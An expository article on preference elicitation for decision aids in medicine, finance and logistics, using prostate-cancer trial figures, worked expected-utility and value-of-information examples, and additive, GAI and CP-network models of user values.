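# Preference elicitation as a bottleneck for automated decision aids in medicine, finance and logistics

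## What a decision aid must know: outcomes, probabilities and values

A decision aid is software that recommends or makes decisions for a particular user, such as a patient choosing a treatment, a saver choosing investments or a company choosing among suppliers' bids. It needs a model of the likely results of each available action and a measure of how much the user values each possible result. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, treats these two inputs separately and has a standard rule for combining them.

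### One choice, taken apart

Leaving radiotherapy aside, a man with cancer that has not spread beyond his prostate has two options. He can have the prostate removed, or he can wait, with regular tests, and have treatment later if the tests show he needs it. Surgery and waiting are the *actions*. The *outcomes* are the possible results he cares about: spread of the cancer, death from it, urinary leakage, loss of sexual function, or none of these.

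Medical research has to establish how likely each outcome is under each action, and for localized prostate cancer the evidence is unusually good. ProtecT, a trial in the United Kingdom, randomly assigned 1,643 men to monitoring, surgery or radiotherapy. After a median of 15 years, Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues (2023) found that 2.2% of the surgery group and 3.1% of the monitoring group had died of prostate cancer, with no significant difference in these deaths among the three groups. The cancer had spread in 4.7% of the surgery group and 9.4% of the monitoring group. Side effects were more common in the surgery group. Donovan, Hamdy and colleagues found in *Patient-Reported Outcomes 12 Years after Localized Prostate Cancer Treatment* that 24% of the surgery group wore at least one pad a day for leakage in year 12, against 11% of the monitoring group. In year 7, 18% of the surgery group had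 erections firm enough for intercourse, against 30% of the monitoring group, though that gap had closed by year 12.

Surgery roughly halves the chance that the cancer spreads and roughly doubles the chance of long-term leakage. Whether the man should have surgery depends on how bad each outcome would be for him. Donovan and colleagues deliberately set no threshold for a clinically relevant difference, so that patients and clinicians could judge for themselves.

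A doctor also cannot infer a patient's values from his symptoms, because two men with the same urinary leakage may well value it very differently. *Function* (how well the bladder works, for example) and *bother* (how much the symptom annoys the patient or gets in his way) correlate only weakly. *The Relative Impact of Urinary and Sexual Function vs Bother* compared how strongly each predicted the value that 1,617 men with prostate cancer put on their state of health. The coefficient for bother was 3.7 times that for function for urinary symptoms and 20.8 times for sexual symptoms.

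The rule for combining probabilities and values is short. In the notation of Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, lightly adapted, it reads:

EU(d, u) = Σₛ Pr(s | d) · u(s)

Here d is a decision, s is a possible outcome, Pr(s | d) is the probability of s if the aid takes decision d, and u(s) measures how much the user values s, usually on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. The sum over all possible outcomes is the *expected utility* of d, which is the average utility of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The best decision is the one with the highest expected utility.

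In this formula, the probabilities Pr(s | d) are the *dynamics*, and the numbers u(s) together form the user's *utility function*. *Preference elicitation* means obtaining enough information about a user's utility function to decide well for that user. Boutilier notes that utility functions can vary widely between users even where the dynamics are the same for everybody.

A small calculation shows how much can hang on the second half. Cut the prostate decision down to three outcomes and pretend that they exclude one another (in life a man can have both leakage and a cancer that spreads). With the trial's figures for spread and for pads, the numbers are:

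| Outcome | Probability after surgery | Probability with monitoring | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cancer spreads | 0.047 | 0.094 | 0 |
| Long-term leakage | 0.240 | 0.110 | differs between men |
| Neither | 0.713 | 0.796 | 1 |

Suppose a man would regard leakage as a nuisance and gives it a utility of 0.9. Surgery then has an expected utility of 0.713 + 0.24 × 0.9 = 0.929, and monitoring has 0.895, so he should have the operation. If he would find leakage miserable and gives it 0.5, surgery has 0.833 and monitoring 0.851, so he should wait. The two options tie at a utility of about 0.64. The example leaves out a great deal, including sexual function, the operation itself and the man's age, and nobody should choose a treatment by it. But it shows that two men facing the same probabilities can need opposite advice because their utilities differ.

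A model of outcomes that serves many users can still go out of date, even when it comes from a trial as good as ProtecT. Rodríguez-Parras, Román-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance*, point out that more than a third of the men in the trial had intermediate- or high-risk disease, and that their doctors monitored them mainly with a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA). Surveillance now also relies on magnetic resonance imaging and repeat biopsies, and it has become the preferred first strategy for suitable men with confirmed low-risk cancer. The trial's percentages therefore do not transfer directly to those men.

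### Putting a number on an outcome

Few people could say offhand whether leakage has a utility of 0.9 or 0.5. The classical way to find out is the *standard gamble*, which asks the user to choose between an outcome for sure and a lottery between the best and worst outcomes. Suppose a user is indifferent between living with leakage for sure and a lottery with a 0.7 chance of the best outcome and a 0.3 chance of the worst. The lottery has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Since the user is indifferent between the two, leakage must also have a utility of 0.7.

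Interviewers usually approach the point of indifference in steps. In *What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place* (2025), a study of breast reconstruction after cancer, an interview may open with a choice between a good reconstruction for certain and a gamble with a 95% chance of an excellent one and a 5% chance of a poor one. If the patient takes the gamble, the interviewer worsens the odds to 90% and 10%, and continues until she prefers the certain result. Medical researchers often use perfect health and immediate death as the ends of the scale. *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures* (2025), on people with glioma, a type of brain tumour, uses this scale, so the utility of a state of health is the chance of perfect health at which the respondent is indifferent.

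Naming an exact probability is hard, and a small difference can change the decision. In the prostate example, a man who settles on 0.7 should have surgery, which has an expected utility of 0.881 against 0.873 for waiting. If he settles on 0.6, he should wait, by 0.862 to 0.857. An easier version of the question fixes the probability in advance and requires only a yes or a no. Boutilier (2014), in *2534 Lecture 3*, calls this a bound query. Each answer gives less information, because it shows only whether the utility is above or below a single value, but sometimes an aid needs nothing more. One reliable answer to a question posed at 0.64 would decide the simplified prostate case. This is why elicitation is defined as obtaining *enough* information about the utility function, not all of it.

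A theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 justifies treating such answers as numbers. It applies to a person whose preferences among lotteries satisfy four conditions. Roughly, the person can compare any two lotteries; the preferences never run in a circle; no outcome is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it cannot be outweighed; and mixing the same third lottery into both of two lotteries does not reverse the preference between them. For any such person, there is a utility function under which the preferred lottery always has the higher expected utility. The theorem leaves the zero and the unit of the scale open, so the worst outcome can be set to 0 and the best to 1 without losing information. For the same reason, one user's 0.7 is not comparable with another's. Real people's answers do not always meet the four conditions, which complicates elicitation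 in practice.

Quinlan, O'Brien and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying patient preferences for symptomatic breast clinic referral*, carried out the whole procedure with 35 women in Dublin. The researchers asked the women, who had no symptoms, to imagine breast symptoms that might mean cancer, and compared immediate referral to a specialist clinic with watchful waiting under a family doctor. Each woman answered standard gambles for 11 possible resulting health states, and her utility for each state was one minus the highest risk of death she would accept to avoid it. The researchers then used the same probabilities for every woman to compute the expected utility of each option. Waiting had the higher expected utility for 25 women and referral for 10, a split that can only come from differences in the women's utilities.

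The same study also shows why an aid needs accurate probabilities as well as patients' values. Quinlan and colleagues found no figure in the literature for the chance of cancer among women who go back to their doctor after a period of waiting, so they used a clinical estimate of 10%. When they raised it to 18%, the top of their plausible range, the number of women for whom waiting was best fell from 25 to 10. If the true figure were 18%, an aid that used 10% would have misadvised 15 of these women, even with a perfect record of their values.

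Many decision analyses do not account for how values differ between individuals. Mehta, Hoffer-Hawlik and colleagues (2020), in *Immediate Versus Delayed Hip Arthroscopy for Femoroacetabular Impingement*, compared immediate with delayed keyhole surgery for a painful hip condition. They asked 70 patients to rate states of health from 0 to 100, averaged the ratings, and obtained an expected value of 78.27 for immediate surgery and 72.63 for delayed surgery. This approach may be good enough for a guideline or an insurer's rule, but a decision aid acts for one person, and an average over 70 patients does not show how many of them would have done better to wait.

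### Why a ranking is not enough

Ranking outcomes would be much easier for users than answering questions about gambles. A ranking would be enough if every action led to one certain outcome and all actions cost the same, because the aid could choose the action with the highest-ranked outcome. It is not enough when outcomes are uncertain. The two men in the prostate example both rank "neither" first, leakage second and spread last, yet one should have surgery and the other should wait. They differ in how much worse they consider leakage than "neither", which a ranking does not record.

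A decision aid needs more than a ranking of outcomes, even when the outcomes are already numbers. Almost everyone would rank twenty healthy years above ten, and ten above immediate death. Most people would also take ten healthy years for certain over an even chance of twenty years or immediate death, although the expected length of life is the same. On a scale where twenty years count as 1 and immediate death as 0, that choice implies a value above 0.5 for ten years, while preferring the gamble implies a value below 0.5. The same applies to sums of money, so an investment aid has very little to work with if its only information is that the user prefers more money to less.

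Even without uncertainty, a ranking of outcomes can be useless if the better ones cost more. In an example from Boutilier's lecture, a company invites bids from suppliers, and software finds that the cheapest way to divide the business among them costs $57,500. The buyer objects that this gives too much to one supplier, Joe, but an allocation that gives him less costs $62,000. The buyer clearly prefers a smaller share for Joe and a lower price, but has to decide whether the smaller share is worth the extra $4,500. Buyers find it difficult to say what they would pay to cut Joe's share by one percentage point. In the practice the lecture describes, they add a constraint, run the software again, look at the new price and repeat, often hundreds of times, until an allocation satisfies them.

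### Decisions that unfold over time

In the prostate example, a man who chooses to wait is choosing a plan that includes further decisions. Doctors in the ProtecT trial measured each monitored man's PSA level every three months in the first year and every six to twelve months after that. A rise of at least 50% within a year triggered a review, which could lead to more monitoring, further tests or treatment. Hamdy and colleagues report that 61% of the monitoring group had received surgery or radiotherapy by the end of the 15-year follow-up.

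The usual model for such cases is the *Markov decision process* (MDP), which consists of states (the man's situation at a given time, such as his latest test results), the actions open in each state, dynamics and a reward function. The dynamics give Pr(s′ | s, a), the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action. The *reward function* R(s, a) gives the utility that the user receives at each step. A solution is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state. The best policy has the highest expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The reward function represents the user's preferences, so two users who share every state, action and probability can still need different policies. COACH, a system that prompts people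 with Alzheimer's disease, uses a variant of the MDP for situations in which the software cannot observe the state directly. Boutilier describes its reward function as the preferences of patient and caregiver, which the developers assessed indirectly, through observation and critique of the system's policy.

A line of AI research that began around 1999 holds that, for many decision aids, developers can model the dynamics once and use the same model for every user. On this view, the obstacle to deployment is eliciting users' utilities.

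## Why values can be harder to learn than dynamics

### How the claim arose

*Reasoning With Conditional Ceteris Paribus Preference Statements*, a 1999 conference paper by Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (online copy dated 2013), is an early statement of this view. (*Ceteris paribus* means "all else being equal".) They wrote that in many applications the available actions are fixed and have "well-understood dynamics", so only the user's preferences vary. Their examples were medical diagnosis and product configuration, such as a sales program that helps customers put together a computer system. For this paper, they also assumed that each action has one certain outcome, and in a footnote they set aside any doubt about the dynamics. That assumption is much safer in product configuration, where the customer receives the computer she orders, than in medicine.

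A year later, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) made a fuller argument in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*. They studied decisions about prenatal testing, where outcomes are uncertain. They held that researchers know how to obtain probabilities, from experts or from data, but that utilities are "inherently harder" to obtain. They gave three reasons: an aid has to elicit utilities again for every user, people find the questions difficult and answer them badly, and there are too many outcomes to ask about. They also criticized the usual shortcut of giving every patient the same "universal" utility function, which had led to a recommendation of prenatal testing for all women over 35. In their model, the best choice depended heavily on how a woman regarded a miscarriage and the birth of a child with Down's syndrome, so a single rule was bound to misadvise some women.

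Later papers widened the claim. In 2002 Boutilier called preference elicitation arguably one of the more important problems facing AI. He also built the claim into his formal model, in which the system knows the effects of every decision and lacks only the utility function. In *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (2006), Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues wrote that in many situations the decisions and their effects are fixed while utilities vary widely. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2009; online copy 2012), by Regan and Boutilier, extended the claim to decisions that unfold over time. They argued that the dynamics of an MDP are often relatively stable, while its reward function depends on the user. In the slides for his talk *Preference Elicitation with Subjective Features* (2009), Boutilier put the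 problem under the heading "The Preference Bottleneck in AI".

These are mostly statements of motivation from the opening pages of papers about elicitation. None of the papers measures how hard it is to learn the dynamics and the utilities for the same decision, so the claim has to rest on the arguments for it. Boutilier is also an author of all of these papers except the one by Chajewska and colleagues. Other researchers evidently did not think that the dynamics were the easy part, since Regan and Boutilier noted that most algorithms for imprecisely specified MDPs dealt with uncertain transitions.

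### Where the difficulty comes from

Data on dynamics accumulate across users. Each man in the ProtecT trial contributed to estimates that any later patient can use. One patient's utilities can help estimate the next patient's, but they do not settle what that patient wants. Chajewska and colleagues took utility functions that an earlier study had elicited from 51 pregnant women, estimated how utilities vary among such women, and used the estimate as a starting point for each new patient. Developers can therefore pool data on values to learn which ones are common, but they still have to find out which of these each patient holds.

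Utilities also cannot be observed directly. A nurse can count pads and a laboratory can measure PSA, but no instrument can measure how bad a month of leakage was for the man who had it. Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, often assume that the software can observe the reward. Regan and Boutilier call this a "convenient fiction", except in special settings with simple and objective measures of performance.

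A user's choices carry some information about his values. In the simplified prostate example, a man who knows the trial's figures and chooses surgery must give leakage a utility of at least about 0.64. But this is only one bound, and it holds only if he understood the figures. Boutilier and colleagues pointed out in 2006 that methods based on behaviour often need a lot of data to support firm conclusions about a user. Hardly anyone makes enough choices about cancer treatment to provide that much data.

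The alternative is to ask people for their preferences, but they are bad at putting numbers on them. Chajewska and colleagues cite evidence that different elicitation techniques give very different results for the same person. They also report that respondents need training beforehand and that a significant percentage still give inconsistent answers. Even within the standard gamble, the result depends on the order in which the interviewer varies the odds. Experts misjudge probabilities too, but a hospital can check a forecast of 5% surgical mortality against the outcomes of its next thousand patients, and no such check exists for a utility of 0.7.

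Users may not have a fixed value for the software to learn. In his 2009 slides, Boutilier says one drawback of standard queries is that they leave no room for users to explore or construct their preferences. A patient who has never thought about leakage may form a view only while answering questions about it. Users may also think in terms that the software lacks. One car buyer uses "safe" to mean airbags and crash-test ratings, while another means good brakes and tyres, and a catalogue has no entry for safety itself.

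The number of outcomes also makes values hard to learn. The prenatal model describes an outcome by five attributes, such as the type of test and whether the woman loses the pregnancy, and they combine into 108 outcomes. Removing the impossible and very unlikely ones leaves more than 70. At five gambles per outcome, that would take over 350 questions, and Chajewska and colleagues doubt that many people would use a tool that required an interview of several hours. The numbers are larger for consumer products. A car-rental problem in Boutilier's slides has 26 variables and 61 billion possible configurations.

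Size alone does not show that utilities are harder to learn than dynamics. Regan and Boutilier tested their method on a small problem with 90 states and 10 actions, in which software divides computing resources between two servers. The reward function has 900 entries, one for each pair of state and action. A full table of transition probabilities would have 81,000, because each pair could in principle lead to any of the 90 states. The dynamics are manageable here only because two small tables, showing how demand on each server changes, are enough to describe them. This reward function has structure too, as others can. The argument from size therefore depends on the earlier reasons, since records of what happened can fill in a large table of probabilities, but the entries in a table of rewards have to come from users' answers. In this problem the "users" are the servers, and working out each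 answer takes intensive computation.

The last difficulty arises only when decisions unfold over time. Users may confuse the immediate reward of a state or action with its long-term value, because a state can seem good simply for making other good states reachable. Suppose a biopsy is unpleasant enough to lower a man's utility by 0.05 but brings him an expected gain of 0.20 later by catching cancer early. If asked how he values a biopsy, he may well report the net benefit, 0.15. An aid that records 0.15 as the immediate reward will add the later 0.20 when it plans ahead, for a total of 0.35. This counts early detection twice, so the aid will recommend too many biopsies. Regan and Boutilier's own method does not solve this problem. They suggest asking users to compare whole policies or sequences of events, but comparing policies is demanding, and a full sequence may contain a lot of irrelevant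 detail.

### The same for everyone, known, and constant

The papers word this claim differently. The 1999 paper calls the dynamics "well-understood", the 2002 paper describes them as fixed across users, and the 2009 paper calls them "relatively stable". These are different properties, and dynamics can have one without the others.

A model of the dynamics can be the same for all patients and still give each of them an individual prediction. For example, the probability of a chromosomal abnormality rises with the mother's age, but one formula can serve a woman of 20 and a woman of 45 because it takes age as an input, and her age is in her medical record. The formula is no longer enough when patients respond differently to a treatment for reasons that nobody has measured. It then predicts an average response, and the remaining differences between patients are as hidden as their utilities.

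Medical researchers have gone further in tailoring predictions to patients than in tailoring values. *Use of large-scale HRQoL datasets to generate individualised predictions and inform patients* draws on large collections of patients' own reports of their health-related quality of life (HRQoL) to predict how a new patient will fare after surgery. It scores all the predictions with one published set of weights, as though everyone valued health in the same way. Yet it concedes that preferences are likely to differ substantially even within groups of patients. Individual elicitation would not fit easily into this system, because each patient would also have to decide before surgery how small an improvement still matters. *The Paradigm Shift From Patient to Health Consumer*, a review of how health systems assess value, concludes that "there is no average patient" and adds that many assessments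 still rely on averages.

A formula could to some extent predict a user's utilities from her circumstances, as it predicts risks from her age. Chajewska and colleagues mention that practitioners have observed that women who personally know a child with Down's syndrome are more likely to rate an outcome involving such a child as less desirable. An aid could use facts like this to improve its first guess, but it would still have to ask the user about her preferences.

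A quantity can also be the same for everyone but unknown. Quinlan and colleagues, for example, had only a clinical estimate of the chance of cancer after a period of waiting. Similarly, all holders of a fund face the same investment returns, but none of them knows what those returns will be. Conversely, values can differ between users and still be known. A traveller who tells a booking site that they always want the cheapest direct flight has given it most of the information it needs.

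Both dynamics and values can change over time. The dynamics of prostate monitoring have changed since the ProtecT trial, although the old figures were well established and shared across users. Boutilier's 2002 model assumes that the user's utility function never changes. That is reasonable for the length of an interview, but much less so for a man whose monitoring may last 15 years and who may come to see leakage, or the strain of waiting, quite differently. Keeping values up to date takes more work, because researchers can re-estimate changed dynamics once for all users, whereas an aid has to go back to each user whose values may have changed.

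### Testing which input is the bottleneck

Something that is hard to learn is not necessarily worth learning. The *value of information* is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before deciding. It applies to both utilities and probabilities, so it can be used to compare the benefit of learning each. Health economists already use it to set research priorities. *Cost-effectiveness of combined veno-arterial extracorporeal membrane oxygenation and Impella support (ECPELLA)*, an economic evaluation of two heart-support devices used together, applies it to all uncertain parameters at once and to groups of parameters separately, which helps to show where more evidence would be most useful.

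A patient must choose between surgery and waiting. If he waits, he has a 0.80 chance of full health (utility 1) and otherwise dies (utility 0), so waiting has an expected utility of 0.80. Surgery kills 5% of patients and leaves every survivor with a side effect. Life with that side effect has utility u, so the expected utility of surgery is 0.95 × u. The aid assigns equal probability to u = 0.95 and u = 0.70. The average is 0.825, which gives surgery an expected utility of 0.95 × 0.825 = 0.78375. If the aid has to decide now, it should recommend waiting.

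Suppose the decision aid can learn u first. If u is 0.95, surgery has an expected utility of 0.9025, and the patient should have the operation. If u is 0.70, surgery has an expected utility of only 0.665, less than the 0.80 from waiting, so he should wait. Averaged over the two possibilities, his expected utility is (0.9025 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.85125. Learning u therefore adds 0.05125 to the 0.80 he would otherwise expect.

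Now suppose that mortality is also uncertain, at 3% or 7% with equal chance, and that the aid can learn it instead of u. At 7%, waiting is still better. At 3%, surgery has an expected utility of 0.97 × 0.825 = 0.80025, slightly above the 0.80 for waiting. Averaged over the two rates, the better option gives 0.800125, so learning the mortality rate is worth 0.000125, which is 1/410 of the value of learning u. Once the aid knows u, learning the mortality rate adds nothing, because surgery is better at both rates if u is 0.95 and waiting is better at both if u is 0.70.

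Different numbers reverse the result. Let u be 0.83 or 0.85 and mortality be 0% or 10%, again with equal chances. The average value of surgery is 0.95 × 0.84 = 0.798, so without more information the aid should again recommend waiting, which has a value of 0.80. There is a 50% chance of learning that u is 0.85, which would raise the value of surgery to 0.8075, slightly above waiting. Learning that mortality is 0% would raise it to 0.84. Once the aid has the mortality rate, learning u would not change its recommendation.

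| Utility of the side effect | Surgical mortality | Value of learning the utility | Value of learning the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or 0.70 | 3% or 7% | 0.05125 | 0.000125 |
| 0.83 or 0.85 | 0% or 10% | 0.00375 | 0.02 |

In both rows, the mortality rate is the same for all patients, and the utility is private, hard to state and impossible to observe. Utility is therefore hard to elicit for the same reasons in both rows, but it is more valuable to learn than the mortality rate only in the first row. The value of learning either quantity depends on whether the remaining uncertainty about it could change the decision, and by how much.

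Boutilier counts a query as worthwhile only if its value exceeds its cost, which includes the mental burden on the user. If the burden of a careful interview about the side effect were equivalent to a loss of 0.005 in utility, the interview would be well worth holding in the first row but a waste of the patient's time in the second.

The costs of learning the two inputs also behave differently as the number of users grows. The bill for interviews rises with every user, while a study of mortality has to be paid for once and benefits everyone. Even a small gain per person can then justify a large study. In *Value of information analysis of an early intervention for subthreshold panic disorder*, removing all uncertainty about the model's parameters is worth €652 per person to the healthcare system. For the 198,896 people in the target population, that adds up to €129.7 million. (Such sums treat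 one person's health gain as equal to another's, an assumption that advice to a single patient does not need.)

This supports the bottleneck claim better than simply stating that dynamics are well understood. When a decision is common and its dynamics change slowly, the dynamics are worth studying thoroughly, and utilities are then likely to be the largest remaining unknown. The claim is weaker for rare decisions, for dynamics that change quickly, and for shared quantities that no affordable study could estimate precisely.

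One weakness of the test is that it needs a prior over utilities before anyone has asked the user. A developer who wrongly believes that all patients put u between 0.83 and 0.85 will calculate that asking has little benefit. The aid will then not ask, so it won't collect the answers that could correct the mistake.

### The research agenda

If there are too many outcomes to ask about, the utility function can be described with far fewer numbers. In the prenatal example, Chajewska and colleagues suggest that the utility might be a sum of smaller functions, each depending on a few attributes, which would need 27 parameters instead of 108. In *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, Braziunas and Boutilier (2012) apply a general form of this idea to configuring products and searching product databases. The simpler function can represent the user's preferences accurately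 only if they have the structure it assumes.

People have limited patience for answering questions, so the questions should be few and well chosen. Chajewska and colleagues select each question by its value of information and stop when the expected loss from a wrong recommendation is small enough. In their experiments, a handful of questions was often enough, so elicitation is more feasible than their own argument might suggest.

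People cannot state their utilities precisely, so an aid should also be able to decide well when it knows only bounds on them. Boutilier and colleagues do this with minimax regret, which chooses the option with the smallest worst-case loss relative to the user's best option. Regan and Boutilier extend the method to Markov decision processes. Minimax regret needs no prior over utilities, which helps when developers have no data from earlier users. When they do have such data, a prior reduces how much the aid must learn about each new user.

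Nobody can observe utilities directly, so some researchers infer them from behaviour. Users then don't have to answer questions, but the method needs many choices and an assumption about how choices reflect values. Regan and Boutilier propose using observed behaviour alongside queries, so that each choice narrows the range of possible reward functions.

The early papers addressed changing preferences least. In 2002, Boutilier left them as a challenge for future work. Chajewska and colleagues thought an aid could represent the probability that preferences will change in the same way as other uncertainty about utilities, but they called the idea philosophically controversial. An aid that predicts a patient will feel differently in five years also needs a rule for weighing his current preferences against his later ones, which a probability distribution does not provide.

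## Describing a user's values with few numbers

Chajewska and colleagues used a simplified version of a prenatal testing model from Stanford Medical Informatics. The simplified model describes each outcome by five attributes, which are the test the woman has (none, chorionic villus sampling or amniocentesis), whether the fetus has Down's syndrome, what happens to the pregnancy (it continues, miscarries or is electively terminated), the woman's knowledge of the fetus's status (accurate, inaccurate or absent), and whether she later has a successful pregnancy. This gives 108 possible outcomes (3 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2), and one more yes-or-no attribute would double that number.

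In *Utilities as Random Variables* (2000; online copy 2013), Chajewska and Koller count 66 realistic outcomes, slightly fewer than Chajewska and colleagues did. Interviewers in this field covered about ten outcomes an hour, so 66 would take more than six hours. Practitioners also told Chajewska and Koller that people tire and become much more likely to answer inconsistently after the first few questions.

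Treating the utility function as a sum of smaller functions reduces the number of values to elicit, because one answer can be reused for many outcomes. One sum with the 27 parameters that Chajewska and colleagues mention has a table for the type of test (3 entries), a table for pregnancy loss and future pregnancy together (6), and a table for fetal status, pregnancy loss and knowledge together (18). Because the type of test has its own table, a woman's answer about the discomfort of amniocentesis applies to every outcome that includes amniocentesis.

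### One attribute at a time

The simplest version gives every attribute a function of its own. Take an aid that recommends flights, and describe a flight by its cabin, its hours in the air, its number of stops and its fare, with three levels of each. There are 81 possible flights. With the best at 1 and the worst at 0, that leaves 79 utilities to find. An *additive* utility function has the form

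u(x) = λ₁v₁(x₁) + λ₂v₂(x₂) + … + λₙvₙ(xₙ)

Here xᵢ is the level of attribute i. The *local value function* vᵢ runs from 0 for the worst level of that attribute to 1 for the best, and the *scaling constant* λᵢ is the attribute's share of the total.

An aid can find the local value functions by asking about one attribute at a time. For example, it can ask a traveller whether he would prefer one stop for certain or a gamble with a 70% chance of no stops and a 30% chance of two. If he is indifferent, one stop has a local value of 0.7. The aid does not need to mention the cabin or the fare, because they cannot change his answer if his utility function is additive.

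The scaling constants do need questions about whole flights. Local values for different attributes are on different scales, so a value of 0.7 for both one stop and premium economy doesn't show which attribute matters more. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2005; online copy 2012) describes the standard remedy. The traveller compares a flight that has one attribute at its best level and is otherwise the worst possible with a gamble between the best and worst possible flights. The attribute's scaling constant is the chance of the best flight at which the traveller likes the two options equally. If that chance is 0.2 for a non-stop flight that is otherwise the worst possible, the scaling constant for stops is 0.2, and having one stop contributes 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 to a flight's utility.

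The traveller now has to supply only seven numbers. Four are the local values of the middle levels, and three are scaling constants. The fourth scaling constant can be calculated from the other three because all four add up to 1.

### When attributes interact

Additive utility rests on the strong condition that the user is indifferent between any two lotteries with the same probabilities for each attribute taken separately. Suppose one lottery is a coin toss between a ten-hour flight in business class and a two-hour flight in economy, and another is a coin toss between a ten-hour flight in economy and a two-hour flight in business class. Both offer a 50% chance of business class and a 50% chance of a long flight. A traveller who wants business class mainly to sleep will prefer the first lottery, so no additive function can represent his preferences.

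*Generalized additive independence* (GAI) relaxes the condition. The decision theorist Peter Fishburn introduced the idea, and Bacchus and Grove (1995; online copy 2013), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, gave it the name that AI researchers now use. Attributes that interact go into the same group, and groups may overlap. If the value of the cabin depends on the hours in the air, and so does the annoyance of a stop, the function becomes

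u = u₁(cabin, hours) + u₂(hours, stops) + u₃(fare)

The user now has to be indifferent between two lotteries only if they give the same probability to each combination *within* each group. The two coin tosses differ in their combinations of cabin and hours, so he may prefer one of them. Bacchus and Grove also showed how to draw some of this structure as a graph, with a line between any two attributes that interact. Here, cabin connects to stops only through hours. Once the hours are fixed, the user's utility is the sum of one term for cabin and one for stops.

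Because the groups overlap, the separate parts lose their meaning. Braziunas and Boutilier illustrate this with two numbers, which also work for the flight example. Suppose u₁ is 10 for business class on a short flight and 5 for business class on a long one. This doesn't show that the traveller prefers the short flight, because one can subtract 5 from every short flight in u₁ and add it back in u₂, and do the reverse for long flights. The two entries in u₁ become 5 and 10, while every flight keeps the same total utility. One can split the same utility function in infinitely many ways by moving amounts that depend only on the shared attribute between u₁ and u₂, so it makes no sense to ask a traveller for an entry in u₁.

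Fishburn's repair is to choose a reference level for every attribute and write the utility of any flight in terms of flights that are partly at those levels. With the fare also held at its reference level, and the superscript 0 marking a reference level:

u(cabin, hours, stops) = u(cabin, hours, stops⁰) + u(cabin⁰, hours, stops) − u(cabin⁰, hours, stops⁰)

The last term removes the value of the hours, which the first two terms both include. Every term is now the utility of a complete flight, which a standard gamble can measure.

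Complete outcomes are still hard to think about when they have many attributes, but Braziunas and Boutilier proved that most questions can stay local. A question about cabin and hours must fix the stops, because stops share a group with hours, but it can leave out the fare. If the traveller is comparing a sure thing with a gamble at probability p, the fare adds u₃ to the sure thing and p·u₃ + (1 − p)·u₃ = u₃ to the gamble, so it cancels. The effect of stops does not cancel, because it changes with the hours. The aid needs questions about whole flights only to put the groups on a common scale, using two reference outcomes per group.

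Suppose there are four attributes with three levels each, where the first three form two overlapping pairs and the fourth stands alone. The tables then have 9 + 9 + 3 = 21 entries. Chajewska and Koller work through a case with this structure and find only 17 independent parameters, because value can be shifted between tables without changing the total. Fixing the two ends of the utility scale leaves 15 numbers to elicit, compared with 7 for an additive function and 79 for a function with no assumed structure.

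Somebody still has to decide which attributes belong together. Chajewska and Koller doubt that users can do this themselves, because a utility for one attribute, unlike a probability, has no clear meaning until the other attributes have values. They tried to find the groups statistically, using the answers of the 51 pregnant women whose utilities served as the starting point for the prenatal work. Each woman had valued 22 outcomes by two methods, and the researchers analysed the two sets of answers separately. In both, the best model divided the women into three types whose utility functions had different structures. They caution that 51 women are too few to establish the true structure. If the finding holds up, an aid has to learn the form of a new user's utility function as well as the numbers in it.

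### Preferences without numbers

Many people would rather not use numbers at all. In 1999, Boutilier and colleagues proposed letting users make *ceteris paribus* statements instead. A traveller might say, "I prefer no stops to one stop, all else being equal". Statements can also be conditional, such as "I prefer a window seat on a non-stop flight but an aisle seat on a flight with a stop". The aid stores these statements in a *CP-network*, a diagram in which an arrow runs from stops to seat because the number of stops affects which seat the traveller prefers.

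Three statements rank all four combinations. A non-stop flight with a window seat beats a non-stop flight with an aisle seat, which beats a one-stop flight with an aisle seat, which beats a one-stop flight with a window seat. The middle comparison follows because those two flights differ only in the stop. In general, an aid can show that one outcome is better than another by finding a chain of such single changes, each supported by one of the statements.

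Often no chain links two outcomes. If the traveller prefers non-stop flights and low fares, a cheap non-stop flight is clearly best and an expensive flight with a stop is clearly worst. But her statements don't determine whether she would prefer an expensive non-stop flight or a cheap flight with a stop, which is the choice airlines usually offer her. The same gap appears when one outcome violates a single important preference and another violates two lesser ones. The statements also don't cover risk, which Boutilier and colleagues set aside. They are enough for a program that sorts a product catalogue and drops the options nobody with these preferences would buy, but not for the prostate decision, where two men with the same ranking needed opposite advice. *UCP-Networks* (2001) restores the numbers by combining the arrows of a CP-network with generalized additive utilities.

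### How few questions could ever be enough

A decision aid has to assume some structure in users' values to keep the number of questions reasonable. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* for outcomes described by d objectives, such as survival on the waiting list and the distance that donor hearts travel. If an aid assumes only that utilities are *monotone*, meaning that an improvement on one objective never makes an outcome worse for the user, then finding the exact outcome that maximizes the sum of two people's utilities can require a number of bits of information that grows exponentially with d.

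For every way of choosing half of the objectives, the proof builds a profile that scores equally well on each chosen objective and zero on the rest. Each of the two people may accept or reject any profile independently of the other profiles, and the aid has to find one that both accept, if there is one. Six objectives give 20 such profiles, and 20 objectives give 184,756. The number of bits required grows in proportion to the number of profiles, even for a method that may fail a third of the time. This follows from a known result in the theory of communication.

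This is a worst-case result about an exact optimum for two people. A single user could name her favourite profile in fewer than d bits. But an aid that can only ask her to compare profiles would have to search for it two profiles at a time, so the difficulty remains even with one user.

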